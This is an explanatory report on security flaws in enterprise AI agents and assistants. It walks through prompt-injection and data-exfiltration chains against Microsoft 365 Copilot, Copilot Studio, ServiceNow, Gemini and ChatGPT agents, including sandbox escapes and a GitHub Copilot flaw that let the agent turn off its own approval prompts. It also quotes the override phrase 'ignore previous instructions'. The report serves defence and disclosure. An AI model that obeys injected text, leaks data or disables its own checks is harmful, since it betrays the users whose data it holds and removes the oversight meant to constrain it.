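Internet scans and decoy servers cover only what outsiders can reach. Many companies also have agents that employees built for their colleagues, and checking how these are configured requires access from inside the company. The best-documented case is Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which 50,000 organisations had used within nine months of its release, according to Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024).

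### How an employee builds an agent

*A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes a simplified copy of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built and Microsoft showed in a video. The agent reads a customer service inbox, identifies the employee who handles that customer, and emails the employee the request with some background. Building an agent like this takes about seven steps, and at each one the maker (the employee who builds it) chooses a setting or leaves it unchanged.

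1. Instructions: the maker describes the agent's job in plain English. She can keep this very short, which leaves more for the model to decide.
2. Knowledge: she picks what the agent can search, such as shared folders, uploaded documents or public websites. Sharbat's agent had a list of customers and their representatives.
3. Tools: she adds actions, such as fetching customer records or sending email. Most of them use connectors, which are ready-made links to other services. In its guidance for administrators, Microsoft notes that every connector is available to every maker by default. If a tool needs a login, she also chooses whether it runs under the user's account or her own.
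4. Trigger: the agent can wait for someone to chat with it, or start by itself when an email arrives.
5. Login: Microsoft's own login is on for new agents, but she can choose "No authentication" instead.
6. Sharing: with the Microsoft login on, she can pick which colleagues may use the agent. Without a login she has no such choice, and anyone with the link can chat with it.
7. Publication: she selects the channels, such as Teams or a website. Login changes take effect only when she publishes again, so a maker who turns the login back on and forgets this step leaves the agent open.

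Administrators can restrict most of these choices in advance with data policies, which are rules that block particular connectors, channels or login options.

### The original defaults and what Microsoft changed

Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer and a former security architect at Microsoft, criticised Copilot Studio's defaults at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. According to PC Gamer, he found that the original settings automatically published agents to the web without requiring a login. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024) adds that agents used their maker's credentials by default "for many months". Together, these defaults let a stranger use the maker's access through the agent.

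Bargury's team searched the Internet and found "tens of thousands" of open agents. He gave no exact count, and the figure doesn't show how many held internal data, because companies publish some customer service bots on purpose. The abstract of his 2024 Black Hat talk, *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*, calls data leakage "probable, not just possible". His examples show that leakage was possible, but he would need the share of agents with internal data to show that it was probable.

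In the same year, however, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *Protect Your Copilots* that the Microsoft login was already the default in his own test organisation. He seems to have run his tests around June 2024, so Microsoft had probably changed the default by then, at least for some customers. He also knew of a case where choosing the Microsoft login produced an error, and the agent's maker picked "No authentication" to get it working.

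Rehberger worried most about other settings. Data policies were off by default, as was an option called "secured access", which closes the demonstration website where outsiders can chat with an agent. Agents' internal names also followed a pattern that outsiders could guess. His script found several of Microsoft's own agents, but he couldn't chat with them because Microsoft hadn't published them.

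Bargury told Dark Reading that Microsoft had fixed the issues he reported and given administrators more control. The defaults have since changed as follows:

- Login: Microsoft's guide to data policies describes the Microsoft login as on by default for new agents. A maker who turns it off gets a warning while building the agent and another when publishing it. "Classic" chatbots, an older type, still start without a login, according to Microsoft's guide to login settings.
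- Identity: tools now run under the user's account by default, but makers can still switch to their own. Itelio, which reproduces Microsoft's notices to customers, shows that Microsoft announced an administrator's block on maker credentials for October 2025. A later notice gives August 2026. In both notices, the block is off by default.
- Data policies: an administrator used to have to write a policy and then separately switch on its enforcement for agents. Microsoft turned on enforcement for all customers in January and February 2025, at first without stopping agents that were already published.

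The change to data policies helps only companies that have written a policy. The change to the login default is more useful because it needs no action from anyone, but PC Gamer notes that it did nothing for agents built earlier. The 2021 change to Power Apps had the same limitation. Administrators can now deal with old agents through a control that Microsoft is still testing. Microsoft says the control stops a published agent that breaks the company's login rule from responding until someone corrects it.

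### Microsoft's ten misconfigurations

In February 2026, 18 months after Bargury's talk, Microsoft (2026) published a list of ten misconfigurations that its security researchers had seen in customers' environments. They fall into four groups by cause.

| Cause | Misconfiguration | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Too widely reachable | Agent shared with the whole organisation | Broad sharing is quick and easy |
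| | No login | The maker turns it off for a test or considers it optional |
| Borrowed identity | Maker credentials | They are convenient during development |
| | Passwords or keys written into the agent | The maker pastes them in while fixing a problem |
| Free choice of recipient or address | Email whose recipient the model can choose, or which goes outside the company | The maker adds email for notifications and doesn't restrict it |
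| | Direct web requests that bypass the approved connectors | The maker copies a sample request |
| | No instructions for an agent that plans its own steps | The maker leaves the field empty |
| Neglect | Unused agents, actions and connections | The team moves on to other agents |
| | MCP tools that nobody reviews | The maker copies them from another agent |
| | Agents without an active owner | The owner leaves the company |

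In Sharbat's test, his agent read every email sent to a public address. He emailed it, posing as the source of corrected instructions, and it sent the names of its knowledge sources to the address he specified. A second email got it to list its tools. A rule that let the agent email only colleagues would have stopped both replies, even with the model fully deceived.

Neglected agents are a problem because, even after months without use, they still respond to anyone who calls them, possibly with the permissions of someone who has since changed jobs.

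Microsoft's researchers write that readers might be surprised "how often agents like this exist", but they don't report how many agents or companies they examined, or what share had each problem. Missing logins, hard-coded credentials and excessive sharing were also on Bargury's 2024 list, so safer defaults didn't eliminate these mistakes. Without counts, nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether they became rarer.

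Microsoft published searches that companies can run on their own agents, but the results need to be checked by hand. The search for MCP tools, for example, appears to return every agent that has one, including agents whose tools are properly maintained. Agents without a login also need checking, because some are public on purpose.

### The help desk agent

In Microsoft's main example, a member of a support team builds an agent with simple instructions and uses an MCP tool to connect it to an internal database, so that it can look up customer information. He then decides that it doesn't need a login, because he is sharing it only with colleagues.

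He is wrong about who can use it, because anyone who gets the link can ask it about customers.

Microsoft writes that the help desk agent has more than half of the ten risks but doesn't name them. The description clearly shows a missing login, overly broad access and an unreviewed MCP tool. The agent very likely also uses its maker's credentials. According to Microsoft's guide to login settings, tools that require the user's own credentials stop working if the agent has no login, because the agent can't identify the user. The database tool evidently works, so it must use some stored identity, most likely the maker's. The same guide states that an agent without a login "can only access public information and resources", which the help desk example contradicts.

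Maker credentials give every user the maker's access in the following way:

1. The maker adds the database tool and signs in to the database with his own account.
2. He selects maker-provided credentials for the tool and publishes the agent.
3. A user asks the agent for a customer's phone number.
4. The model calls the tool, and Copilot Studio sends the request to the database under the maker's account.
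5. The database checks whether the maker may read that table. He may, so it returns the record. It doesn't check the user's rights, because it sees only the maker's account.
6. The agent shows the phone number to the user.

The database enforces its rules correctly, but it applies them to the agent's maker instead of the person using the agent. Its log will probably record the maker as the one who read the data, so an investigator may struggle to find out who really did.

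The risks have different corrections:

| Risk in the help desk agent | What someone could do | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| No login | A stranger with the link could ask for customer data | Require the Microsoft login and publish again |
| Access too broad | An employee in any department could do the same | Share the agent only with the support team |
| Maker credentials | Any user could read what the maker can read, and change it if the tool allows | Run the tool under each user's account and give support staff access to the tables they need |
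| Unreviewed MCP tool | A user could trigger functions the help desk doesn't need | Have the IT department approve the tool, remove the extra functions and check it regularly |
| Thin instructions | A user could talk the agent into unrelated tasks | State the agent's purpose and limits |

A login requirement should come first, because sharing limits and user credentials both depend on it. Better instructions help least, because they guide the model without limiting what its tools can do. If a tool can edit records, the damage can go beyond leaked data. In December 2025, for example, Tenable (2025) got a booking agent built in Copilot Studio to change a price and book a free tour.

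### Why makers lend out their access

Maker credentials are popular because makers often want to share data through an agent with colleagues who lack access to it. Duffy (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum in January how to let colleagues get answers from ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, through an agent that used his own read-only access. The fix suggested in a reply from Microsoft's side didn't work. A coworker then told him about the maker-provided credentials option, and he posted it as the solution. A tutorial on Rajeev Pentyala's blog (2025) also presents the option as a way to give users data they have no permission to open.

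Sometimes the product also leaves makers little choice but to use their own credentials. In its guide to user logins, Microsoft recommends the maker's identity only for low-risk uses, such as a weather forecast. But tools can't prompt users to log in on some channels, including mobile apps and the demonstration website, and an agent that starts by itself has no user to prompt. Microsoft warns that if an administrator blocks maker credentials, agents that run on a schedule or in the background will fail. A company that relies on such agents can keep them in a separate environment and block maker credentials in the environments where staff share agents. It would then have to limit what each background agent's account can access.

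### Whether other vendors have the same problem

ServiceNow's AI feature, Now Assist, also had insecure defaults. It lets agents find each other and pass on tasks they can't complete alone. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, found that three defaults together allow this: the default language models support it, agents published to the same channel automatically join the same team, and published agents are visible to each other.

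AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello tested this with an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's. He created a ticket containing hidden instructions to copy the text of a confidential ticket into his own. When an administrator asked a simple agent to categorise Costello's ticket, the agent followed the instructions and called a more powerful agent that could edit records. The confidential text then appeared in Costello's ticket, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

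The agents in this test used the administrator's rights because she had started the task. Running an agent with the rights of the person who starts the task fixes the problem of maker credentials in the help desk agent, but it doesn't protect against indirect prompt injection when that person has extensive rights. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow told him that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello recommends having a person approve sensitive actions and putting powerful agents in separate teams.

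The best-known Google case was a flaw in Dialogflow CX itself, Google's service for building customer service chatbots. Developers can add short programs to these chatbots. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that all the chatbots with such programs in one customer project shared a workspace that Google managed. Anyone allowed to edit one of these chatbots could replace a file in the workspace and take over the others. The attacker could then read customers' conversations and have the chatbots ask for passwords. Google fully fixed the flaw in June 2026, seven months after Varonis reported it, and Varonis knew of no real attacks.

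Customers could not see or change the shared workspace, so this was a bug in Google's product rather than a misconfiguration. They did control who could edit agents, and The Hacker News (2026) describes that permission as the only access an attacker needed.

Two other findings about Google are more like the Copilot Studio cases. Tenable (2025) found that some Dialogflow tools ran under a service account with broad permissions, so anyone who could edit one of these tools could use it to run cloud functions they could not otherwise run. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, used the default permissions of agents on Google's Vertex AI platform to get privileged access to data in a customer's project. Google responded by revising its documentation.

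In ChatGPT's workspace agents, actions such as sending email require the user's approval by default, but Zenity Labs found that an attacker could turn this requirement off through a link. The link contained instructions that OpenAI's agent builder carried out as soon as a logged-in employee clicked it. The employee needed access to the builder and at least one account already connected to ChatGPT. In Zenity's test, the builder created an agent, connected it to the employee's email, turned off the approval requirement and published the agent. The agent then checked the inbox every five minutes for new instructions from the attacker.

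OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June 2026, four days after Zenity reported it. The automatic start was a bug, but the attack also depended on a design choice that let the builder change approval rules in response to plain-language instructions. Any builder that works this way lets injected text change the settings meant to limit its effects.

Companies besides Microsoft also ship agents with insecure defaults. ServiceNow is the clearest example, followed by Google's default permissions. The Dialogflow takeover and the ChatGPT flaw are weaker evidence because the vendors could fix them centrally.

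### The interests behind the findings

Zenity, AppOmni, Varonis, Tenable and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. AppOmni promotes its monitoring tool in its article on the ServiceNow attack, and Zenity uses the ChatGPT flaw to advertise its own. Press reports add little independent confirmation. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) relies on a report Varonis gave it in advance, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* mostly retells Zenity's posts.

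The basic facts are still fairly reliable, because the affected companies fixed the flaws or confirmed the behaviour. The interests of the firms reporting the cases are more likely to affect which ones they publish and how common they make them sound. None of these firms reports testing a random sample of agents.

Microsoft has better access to customers' agents but also has reasons to be selective. Its list pairs each risk with a search in Microsoft Defender, its security product, so the list may omit problems that Defender can't detect. Microsoft also has an interest in attributing problems to makers, the employees who build the agents, rather than to Copilot Studio. One version of the list has little about Copilot Studio's safeguards, while another describes them at length. Even the second version is inconsistent about maker credentials. Microsoft writes there that makers use them partly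 because they are "the default setting of certain tools", but then that tools use the user's credentials by default. A company should therefore check each tool's setting.

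## Demonstrated attacks on generative features inside office products

Researchers have repeatedly made Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, leak data. Agents built in Copilot Studio usually leak data because their makers chose an unsafe setting. Microsoft 365 Copilot avoids many of those mistakes because it comes ready-made and works with the permissions of the employee using it. In a typical attack, researchers send an email, document or link containing instructions, and the assistant leaks data when the employee uses it as usual or clicks once.

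### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

These attacks are possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. SQL injection also lets an outsider's text run as a command, but placeholders fix it completely by keeping that text separate from the query, and models have no equivalent.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, considers comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix. A language model has no equivalent of SQL placeholders to keep a stranger's email separate from the user's question. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the email as data or training the model to give its contents less weight, but these measures only reduce the chance that the model will obey instructions in the email. Filters that block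 known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" are weaker because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways.

Office work adds another difficulty, because AI assistants often have to act on requests they find in data. Suppose an employee asks her assistant to deal with an email in which her manager requests the latest sales figures. The assistant is useful only if it treats the manager's words as a request. Even if it could identify exactly which words came from the email, it would still have to judge which of the email's requests she wants carried out.

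David C says there is a good chance nobody will find a complete fix, though he doesn't claim to have proved that one is impossible. He also points out how long SQL injection lasted despite having a fix. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative features to most of their applications.

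### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described a more general version of the problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that folder.

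Microsoft 365 Copilot already acts with the user's rights, which is the usual remedy for a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority. This doesn't fix the problem, because the instruction Copilot follows may come from a stranger whose email it has just read. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

He recommends a rule from an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do, which in most companies is almost nothing. The rule would stop most of the attacks described here, but it would also stop the assistant from using internal files to answer customers' questions, which is a large part of its appeal.

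### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the system can read private data, it reads text an attacker could have written, and it can send data out.

Microsoft 365 Copilot meets two of these conditions by default, according to Johann Rehberger's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, published on Embrace The Red. It reads the employee's emails, chats and files, and some of these come from outsiders. The product would lose most of its purpose without either, so Rehberger considers a way to send data out the only condition that a vendor can realistically control. Most defences concentrate on it.

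The three conditions describe only data theft. An attacker who wants the assistant to give a false answer or delete a meeting doesn't need to extract any data, so blocking every way to send data out wouldn't prevent those attacks.

### Early demonstrations

In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues coined the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They showed that hidden text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat try to get personal information from the person reading the page. They also built a test email assistant in which a planted message spread itself to the user's contacts.

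In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed that a member of a Slack workspace could post instructions in a public channel and use them to steal an API key from a colleague's private channel. When the colleague asked Slack AI about the key, the answer included a link with the key in its address, and clicking the link sent the key to the attacker. Slack at first described the search behaviour as intended, then released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. In the same month, Michael Bargury gave a talk called "Living off Microsoft Copilot" at the Black Hat conference. In one demonstration, an email made Copilot answer a question about a supplier's bank details with the attacker's account number. The attack did not need to send any data out of the company, because an employee who relied on the answer would have sent the money to the attacker.

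### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak is the best-known attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security company Aim found it in January 2025 and, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. It is called a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. It worked in five stages:

1. The attacker sends the employee an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft has a filter for such messages, but the wording gets past it.
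2. The email waits in the mailbox. To make retrieval more likely, the attacker can send several emails on different subjects or one that covers many, a technique that Checkmarx calls "RAG spraying".
3. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. In the example in Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak*, she asks about earnings reports.
4. Retrieval finds the attacker's email along with the real company data and puts both into the prompt. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an image address that contains some of the data.
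5. Her browser tries to load the image, and this request carries the data to the attacker.

Microsoft had two further defenses at the last stage of this attack. Copilot removed suspicious links and images from its answers, but it missed those written in a less common format that puts the address in a different place from the image. The page also had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the researchers looked for a way through the listed sites, particularly Microsoft's own SharePoint and Teams.

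EchoLeak's contribution was to get through each of Microsoft's defences in sequence without requiring the user to click anything. The separate techniques were not especially new. Willison had already seen attacks of this general kind in about a dozen products, and Zenity Labs notes that researchers had disclosed the route almost a year earlier.

### New ways in and out

The attacks that followed had the same basic structure but used newer features of the products. Rehberger's began with a Word document shared with the victim. When the victim opened it and typed "hi there" to Copilot, instructions in the document made Copilot search the mailbox for a particular email and write a small web page containing its text. Copilot had recently become able to display such pages inside the chat. Microsoft had blocked ordinary images on these pages, but not fonts. When the page requested a font from Rehberger's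 server, the font's address contained the stolen email.

The list of permitted sites did little to stop this. It differed between the web versions of Word, Excel and the main chat, and included test systems and entries that seemed to come from individual employees. Rehberger found the font route partly by asking Copilot for ways to load outside material.

He also showed how one document could affect later conversations. Copilot's memory, which was on by default, stores facts about the user between sessions. An instruction he planted in a biography of Einstein made Copilot remember a preference for displaying passwords on a page that loaded a font from his server. In a new conversation, any password the user pasted in went to that server. Microsoft fixed the memory attack in December 2025 and the leak through fonts in March 2026. In April 2026, its documentation still stated that memory changes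 left no entries in the audit log, so a company investigating such an attack would have had little evidence.

#### One click on a trusted link

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that started with a link to Microsoft's own website, so suspicious-link filters would probably let it through. Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page treated a query inside the link as a prompt, so one click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put the result into an image address.

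The attack then used two older kinds of web flaw to extract the data. Copilot sanitized its answers only after it had finished writing them, but the browser displayed them as they arrived, so it requested the image before the answer was sanitized. The content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's own site, but it allowed requests to Microsoft's Bing, whose image search fetches any picture at a given address. The browser therefore sent the request to Bing, and Bing's server passed the data to the attacker.

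SearchLeak put the attacker's text where the user's own request normally goes, and the model carried it out as if the user had asked. Even perfect separation of instructions and data would not have stopped this attack, because it doesn't depend on the model confusing the two. The web page could have prevented it by requiring the user to read the text and press Enter.

The severity of such attacks is hard to score. Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own system, as The Next Web reports, but gave it only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard scale. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes the difference to the victim's click, which Microsoft counted as user interaction, while the database assessed the flaw as needing none.

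Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) concerns Copilot Personal, a separate consumer product. Links to Copilot Personal normally only filled in the prompt, and the user had to send it. Varonis found that an undocumented addition to the link sent the prompt automatically. The researchers learned of it by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt on its own. One of the refusals included the name of the setting that used to allow this, and the setting still worked.

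The prompt could then search any service the user had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and send the results out through Copilot's ordinary function for reading web pages. In a separate test, a web page with hidden text changed the user's Copilot memory when the user asked for a summary. The change would have survived a new password because it stayed in memory until somebody deleted it. Varonis presents CoSnitch as a danger to companies, which is true mainly where employees connect work accounts to the consumer product.

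#### Code that leaves its sandbox

Office assistants now also write and run short programs, for example to draw a chart from a spreadsheet. Microsoft 365 Copilot runs these programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no Internet connection. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) shows how a document could get out of the sandbox.

*Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) outlines an attack that begins when the victim uploads a Word file containing white text on a white background. The hidden text makes Copilot run the attacker's code, which takes full control of the sandbox and then uses a flaw in the surrounding cloud system to reach the server underneath. Unlike the sandbox, that server has an Internet connection, so the attacker can send prompts to the victim's Copilot session, read the full answers and decide what to ask next. In EchoLeak,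 by contrast, the attacker had to decide in advance what to steal.

The code escaped through a flaw in a component of Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service, which manages containers in the cloud, according to the summary of Lahav's conference talk, *ChatMate* (2026). The researcher's announcement, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026), mentions a $48,000 reward from Microsoft. Escaping a sandbox takes far more skill than writing a deceptive email, so ChatMate was probably beyond most attackers. But a sandbox can also fail in simpler ways. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a malicious add-on for another Microsoft assistant that could take commands from an attacker's server and send back emails, files and chat history.

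#### The three ReLeak chains

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. He works at Cato Networks, which bought Aim in September 2025, and the research comes from the team behind EchoLeak. All three attacks began as EchoLeak did, with an unread email and an ordinary question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains how the data got out:

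- Images: Copilot put the data into an image address, and Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server.
- Files: Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's background processing later opened the file and followed the link.
- Code: Copilot ran a program that got around the sandbox's network restrictions and sent the data directly to an outside server.

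Microsoft's filter for planted instructions stopped none of the three. The image route sent data out through Bing, as SearchLeak had. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, at least six weeks after Varonis announced that SearchLeak was fixed. Whatever Microsoft changed in June evidently didn't close every route through Bing.

The attacks compare as follows. All of them affected Microsoft 365 Copilot except CoSnitch.

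| Attack | Entry | What the user had to do | Way out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Ask an ordinary question | Image address, through a permitted site | By June 2025 |
| Rehberger's font attack | Shared document | Type anything to Copilot in the document | Font on the attacker's server | 5 March 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft site | Click once | Bing's image search | By 15 June 2026 |
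| ChatMate | Word document | Upload it | Connection from the server under the sandbox | June 2026 |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | Link | Click once | Copilot's function for reading web pages | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Ask an ordinary question | Program that reached the Internet | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Email | Ask an ordinary question | Link in a saved file | 11 November 2026 |
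| ReLeak, images | Email | Ask an ordinary question | Image that Bing fetched | 15 November 2026 |

The June date for ChatMate comes from Callahan, while Fiehler confirms only that the fix came before the research was public.

Attackers' ways of getting instructions into an assistant hardly changed over these 18 months, but their ways of getting data out multiplied as assistants gained useful functions such as displaying web pages, saving files and running code. An update can therefore make an assistant less safe even if its model gets better at resisting attacks.

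### Google's Gemini and other assistants

Google has this problem as well as Microsoft. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair attacked Google's Gemini assistant with calendar invitations. The attacker puts instructions in the title of an event and invites the victim. When the victim asks Gemini what is on the calendar, the title enters the prompt along with the real appointments.

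The researchers used planted instructions to make Gemini delete calendar events, start a video call, obtain email subject lines and operate a boiler and window shutters in a connected home. Some of the instructions told Gemini to wait until the user typed a common word such as "thanks", so that the action seemed to be a response to the user's message. Rehberger uses the same delay in his attacks on Copilot. Google added defences before the paper came out and said that malicious hackers had not used the attacks.

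The boiler and shutter attacks also show why stopping data from leaving the victim's account isn't enough. No data left the account, so even a perfect list of permitted sites would have made no difference, but asking the user to confirm the action would have helped.

Leaks through images have been even more widespread. Rehberger reported one in Bing Chat in 2023, and the makers of Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT later had to fix the same kind of flaw. Varonis has also described a one-click attack on the assistant from Atlassian, the maker of the project software Jira. According to Rehberger, Google and OpenAI now let their assistants load a web address automatically only if it is already in a public search index, which an address containing freshly stolen data would not be. He notes that small amounts of data can still get past this check, and he doesn't think Microsoft's assistants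 have a similar one.

Microsoft's products dominate the published cases. Researchers have good reasons to start with them, because they are very widely used and hold valuable company data, and Microsoft pays for vulnerability reports. The number of cases therefore doesn't show that Microsoft's products are the least secure.

### What customers' settings could have prevented

A company could have limited most of these attacks, mainly by reducing the data available to steal. Microsoft 365 Copilot can find anything the employee can open, including files that colleagues shared too widely years ago. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) advises companies to review those permissions. Such a review would have reduced the damage from every attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in the table, but it would not have protected the employee's own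 mailbox, which receives password resets and login codes.

A few settings would have helped against particular attacks:

- Email from outside: keeping it away from the assistant would have blocked EchoLeak and all three ReLeak chains at the first step, unless the attacker wrote from a colleague's hacked account. It would also make the assistant much less useful to anyone who deals with customers.
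- Memory: turning it off would have prevented Rehberger's lasting password theft, but not his theft of a single email.
- Connected services: Varonis recommends that users connect only those they need. A Copilot Personal user who had connected nothing would have lost only chat history and stored memories to CoSnitch.
- Calendar invitations: Google Calendar can be set to add them automatically only from known senders, which would have kept a stranger's event title out of Gemini's prompt.

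Controls on outgoing traffic would mostly have failed against these attacks, though they are usually among the better safeguards. A strict company web filter might have stopped Rehberger's attack, because the employee's own browser contacted his server. In SearchLeak and the ReLeak image attack, the browser contacted only Bing, and the data went on to the attacker from there. In the other two ReLeak chains and ChatMate, the data left directly from Microsoft's cloud and never passed through a company firewall.

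For some of these attacks, probably no setting would have helped, short of turning off the assistant or the function involved. Customers couldn't repair Azure's servers, edit the list of permitted sites or make Copilot clean up its answers earlier. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the sandbox's block on outgoing traffic was a documented protection. An administrator who read the documentation would have believed the ReLeak code route was closed.

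A large advantage of this division of responsibility is that Microsoft could fix the ReLeak flaws on its own servers, so every customer got the fix at once without installing anything, whereas owners of exposed Ollama servers have to install each patch themselves. But customers had to wait for Microsoft's fixes. The ReLeak code attack took about four to seven weeks to fix, and the other two ReLeak attacks took about 12 to 16 weeks. Rehberger's font attack took more than four months, and CoSnitch took about eight months. During that time, customers didn't know about the flaws and could do little about them.

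### Possible attacks and real ones

A successful demonstration shows that an attack was possible on a particular product at a particular time, but not how often attackers try it or how often it would work. Researchers can repeat an attempt on an account they set up themselves until it succeeds, and they rarely report how many attempts failed. The results also go out of date quickly. When Rehberger retried one of his attacks on the consumer version of Copilot a few weeks before his talk, the product consistently blocked his document.

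Varonis, Cato and Rubrik, where Lahav and Fiehler work, all sell security products, so their broader warnings deserve more caution than their technical findings. For example, Cato says that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, but this is hard to judge from three successful attacks without knowing how many other attempts Microsoft's defences stopped.

Different teams kept finding new ways to attack the same product after each fix, so there are probably more. Together, these demonstrations are stronger evidence than any one of them. They also support David C's advice to plan for a model that will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, though they don't prove his view that the problem may be permanent.

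For most of these attacks, nobody has reported real victims. Cato knows of no customers affected by ReLeak, Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch, and ThaiCERT mentions no reports of active attacks using SearchLeak. Headlines sometimes suggest otherwise. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although the "hackers" in its title were Cato's researchers.

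These statements are only partly reassuring. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen at most an odd answer, and the stolen data would have left in what looked like a normal image request. Microsoft can search its own server records for signs of an attack, but Varonis and Cato can see only their own customers and tests, so their statements are weak evidence that no attack took place.

Attackers have also manipulated generative features outside office products. Creative Collaboration's *This Copilot vulnerability could expose emails, 2FA codes, and other sensitive data* (2026) mentions that in June 2026 attackers got Meta's AI support assistant to give them access to some of Instagram's largest accounts. It covers the incident in one sentence and doesn't explain the method. If this is accurate, strangers could talk directly to an assistant that was able to hand over accounts, so the attackers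 didn't need a hidden email or a chain of web flaws.

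## Attacks on coding agents and personal assistants through their settings

Coding agents give their users many more security settings to misconfigure than office assistants like Microsoft 365 Copilot do. A coding agent usually runs on the developer's computer, where it reads the project, edits files and runs commands. It also reads text by strangers, such as bug reports, web pages and downloaded code, so hidden instructions can reach it too. The harm these instructions do depends largely on what the developer lets the agent do without asking.

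### What the settings control

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because much of the research on approval habits has used it. Its settings decide four things:

- Commands: in manual mode, the default on every plan until August 2026, Claude Code reads files freely but, according to Anthropic, asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. If the user answers "don't ask again" to a command, the program saves a rule that allows it in later sessions on that project. Users can also write rules that always ask or always refuse, and a refusal overrides a permission.
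- Folders: the agent works in the project's folder, and writing outside it normally needs separate approval. Some folders inside the project have extra protection, including the one with Claude Code's own settings.
- MCP servers: a developer can connect tool servers for every project or just one, and a project can contain a file that lists its own servers.
- Settings from the project: teams can store permission settings with their code so that every member gets the same ones. A project from a stranger can therefore bring settings too.

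A mode called "bypass permissions" turns off nearly all approval requests. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

The agent's software enforces these rules, so the model can't ignore them even if a malicious instruction has misled it. But the rules for commands only compare text, and the same program can often be started another way. Anthropic warns that a rule that blocks a command "isn't a security boundary around the program".

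Many developers also write security rules in plain English in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads but the program doesn't enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 of these files from public projects. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules it found had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit. A rule against running a particular command can be turned into a refusal rule, but "Never commit secrets or tokens" can't, because the built-in controls don't check the contents of a commit. The study's method missed about a third of the security rules in the files, so the percentages apply only to those it caught. Nothing in the file shows which rules the program will enforce, so a developer may mistake a request to the model for an enforced safeguard.

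### An agent that gives itself permission

Permission rules offer little protection if the agent can change them. In June 2025, Johann Rehberger reported that GitHub Copilot could change its own, a flaw now known as CVE-2025-53773. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that in Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft code editor, the agent could write to project files without approval and saved its changes immediately instead of showing them for review. One of those files held the project's settings, where the agent could enable an experimental setting that turned off every approval request. This setting was present in the ordinary version of the editor.

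Letting the agent edit project files saves a lot of clicking, and keeping settings with the project helps teams. But together, these two design choices allowed a hidden instruction in source code or on a web page to make the agent turn off its own approval requests. The agent could then run any command on the developer's computer.

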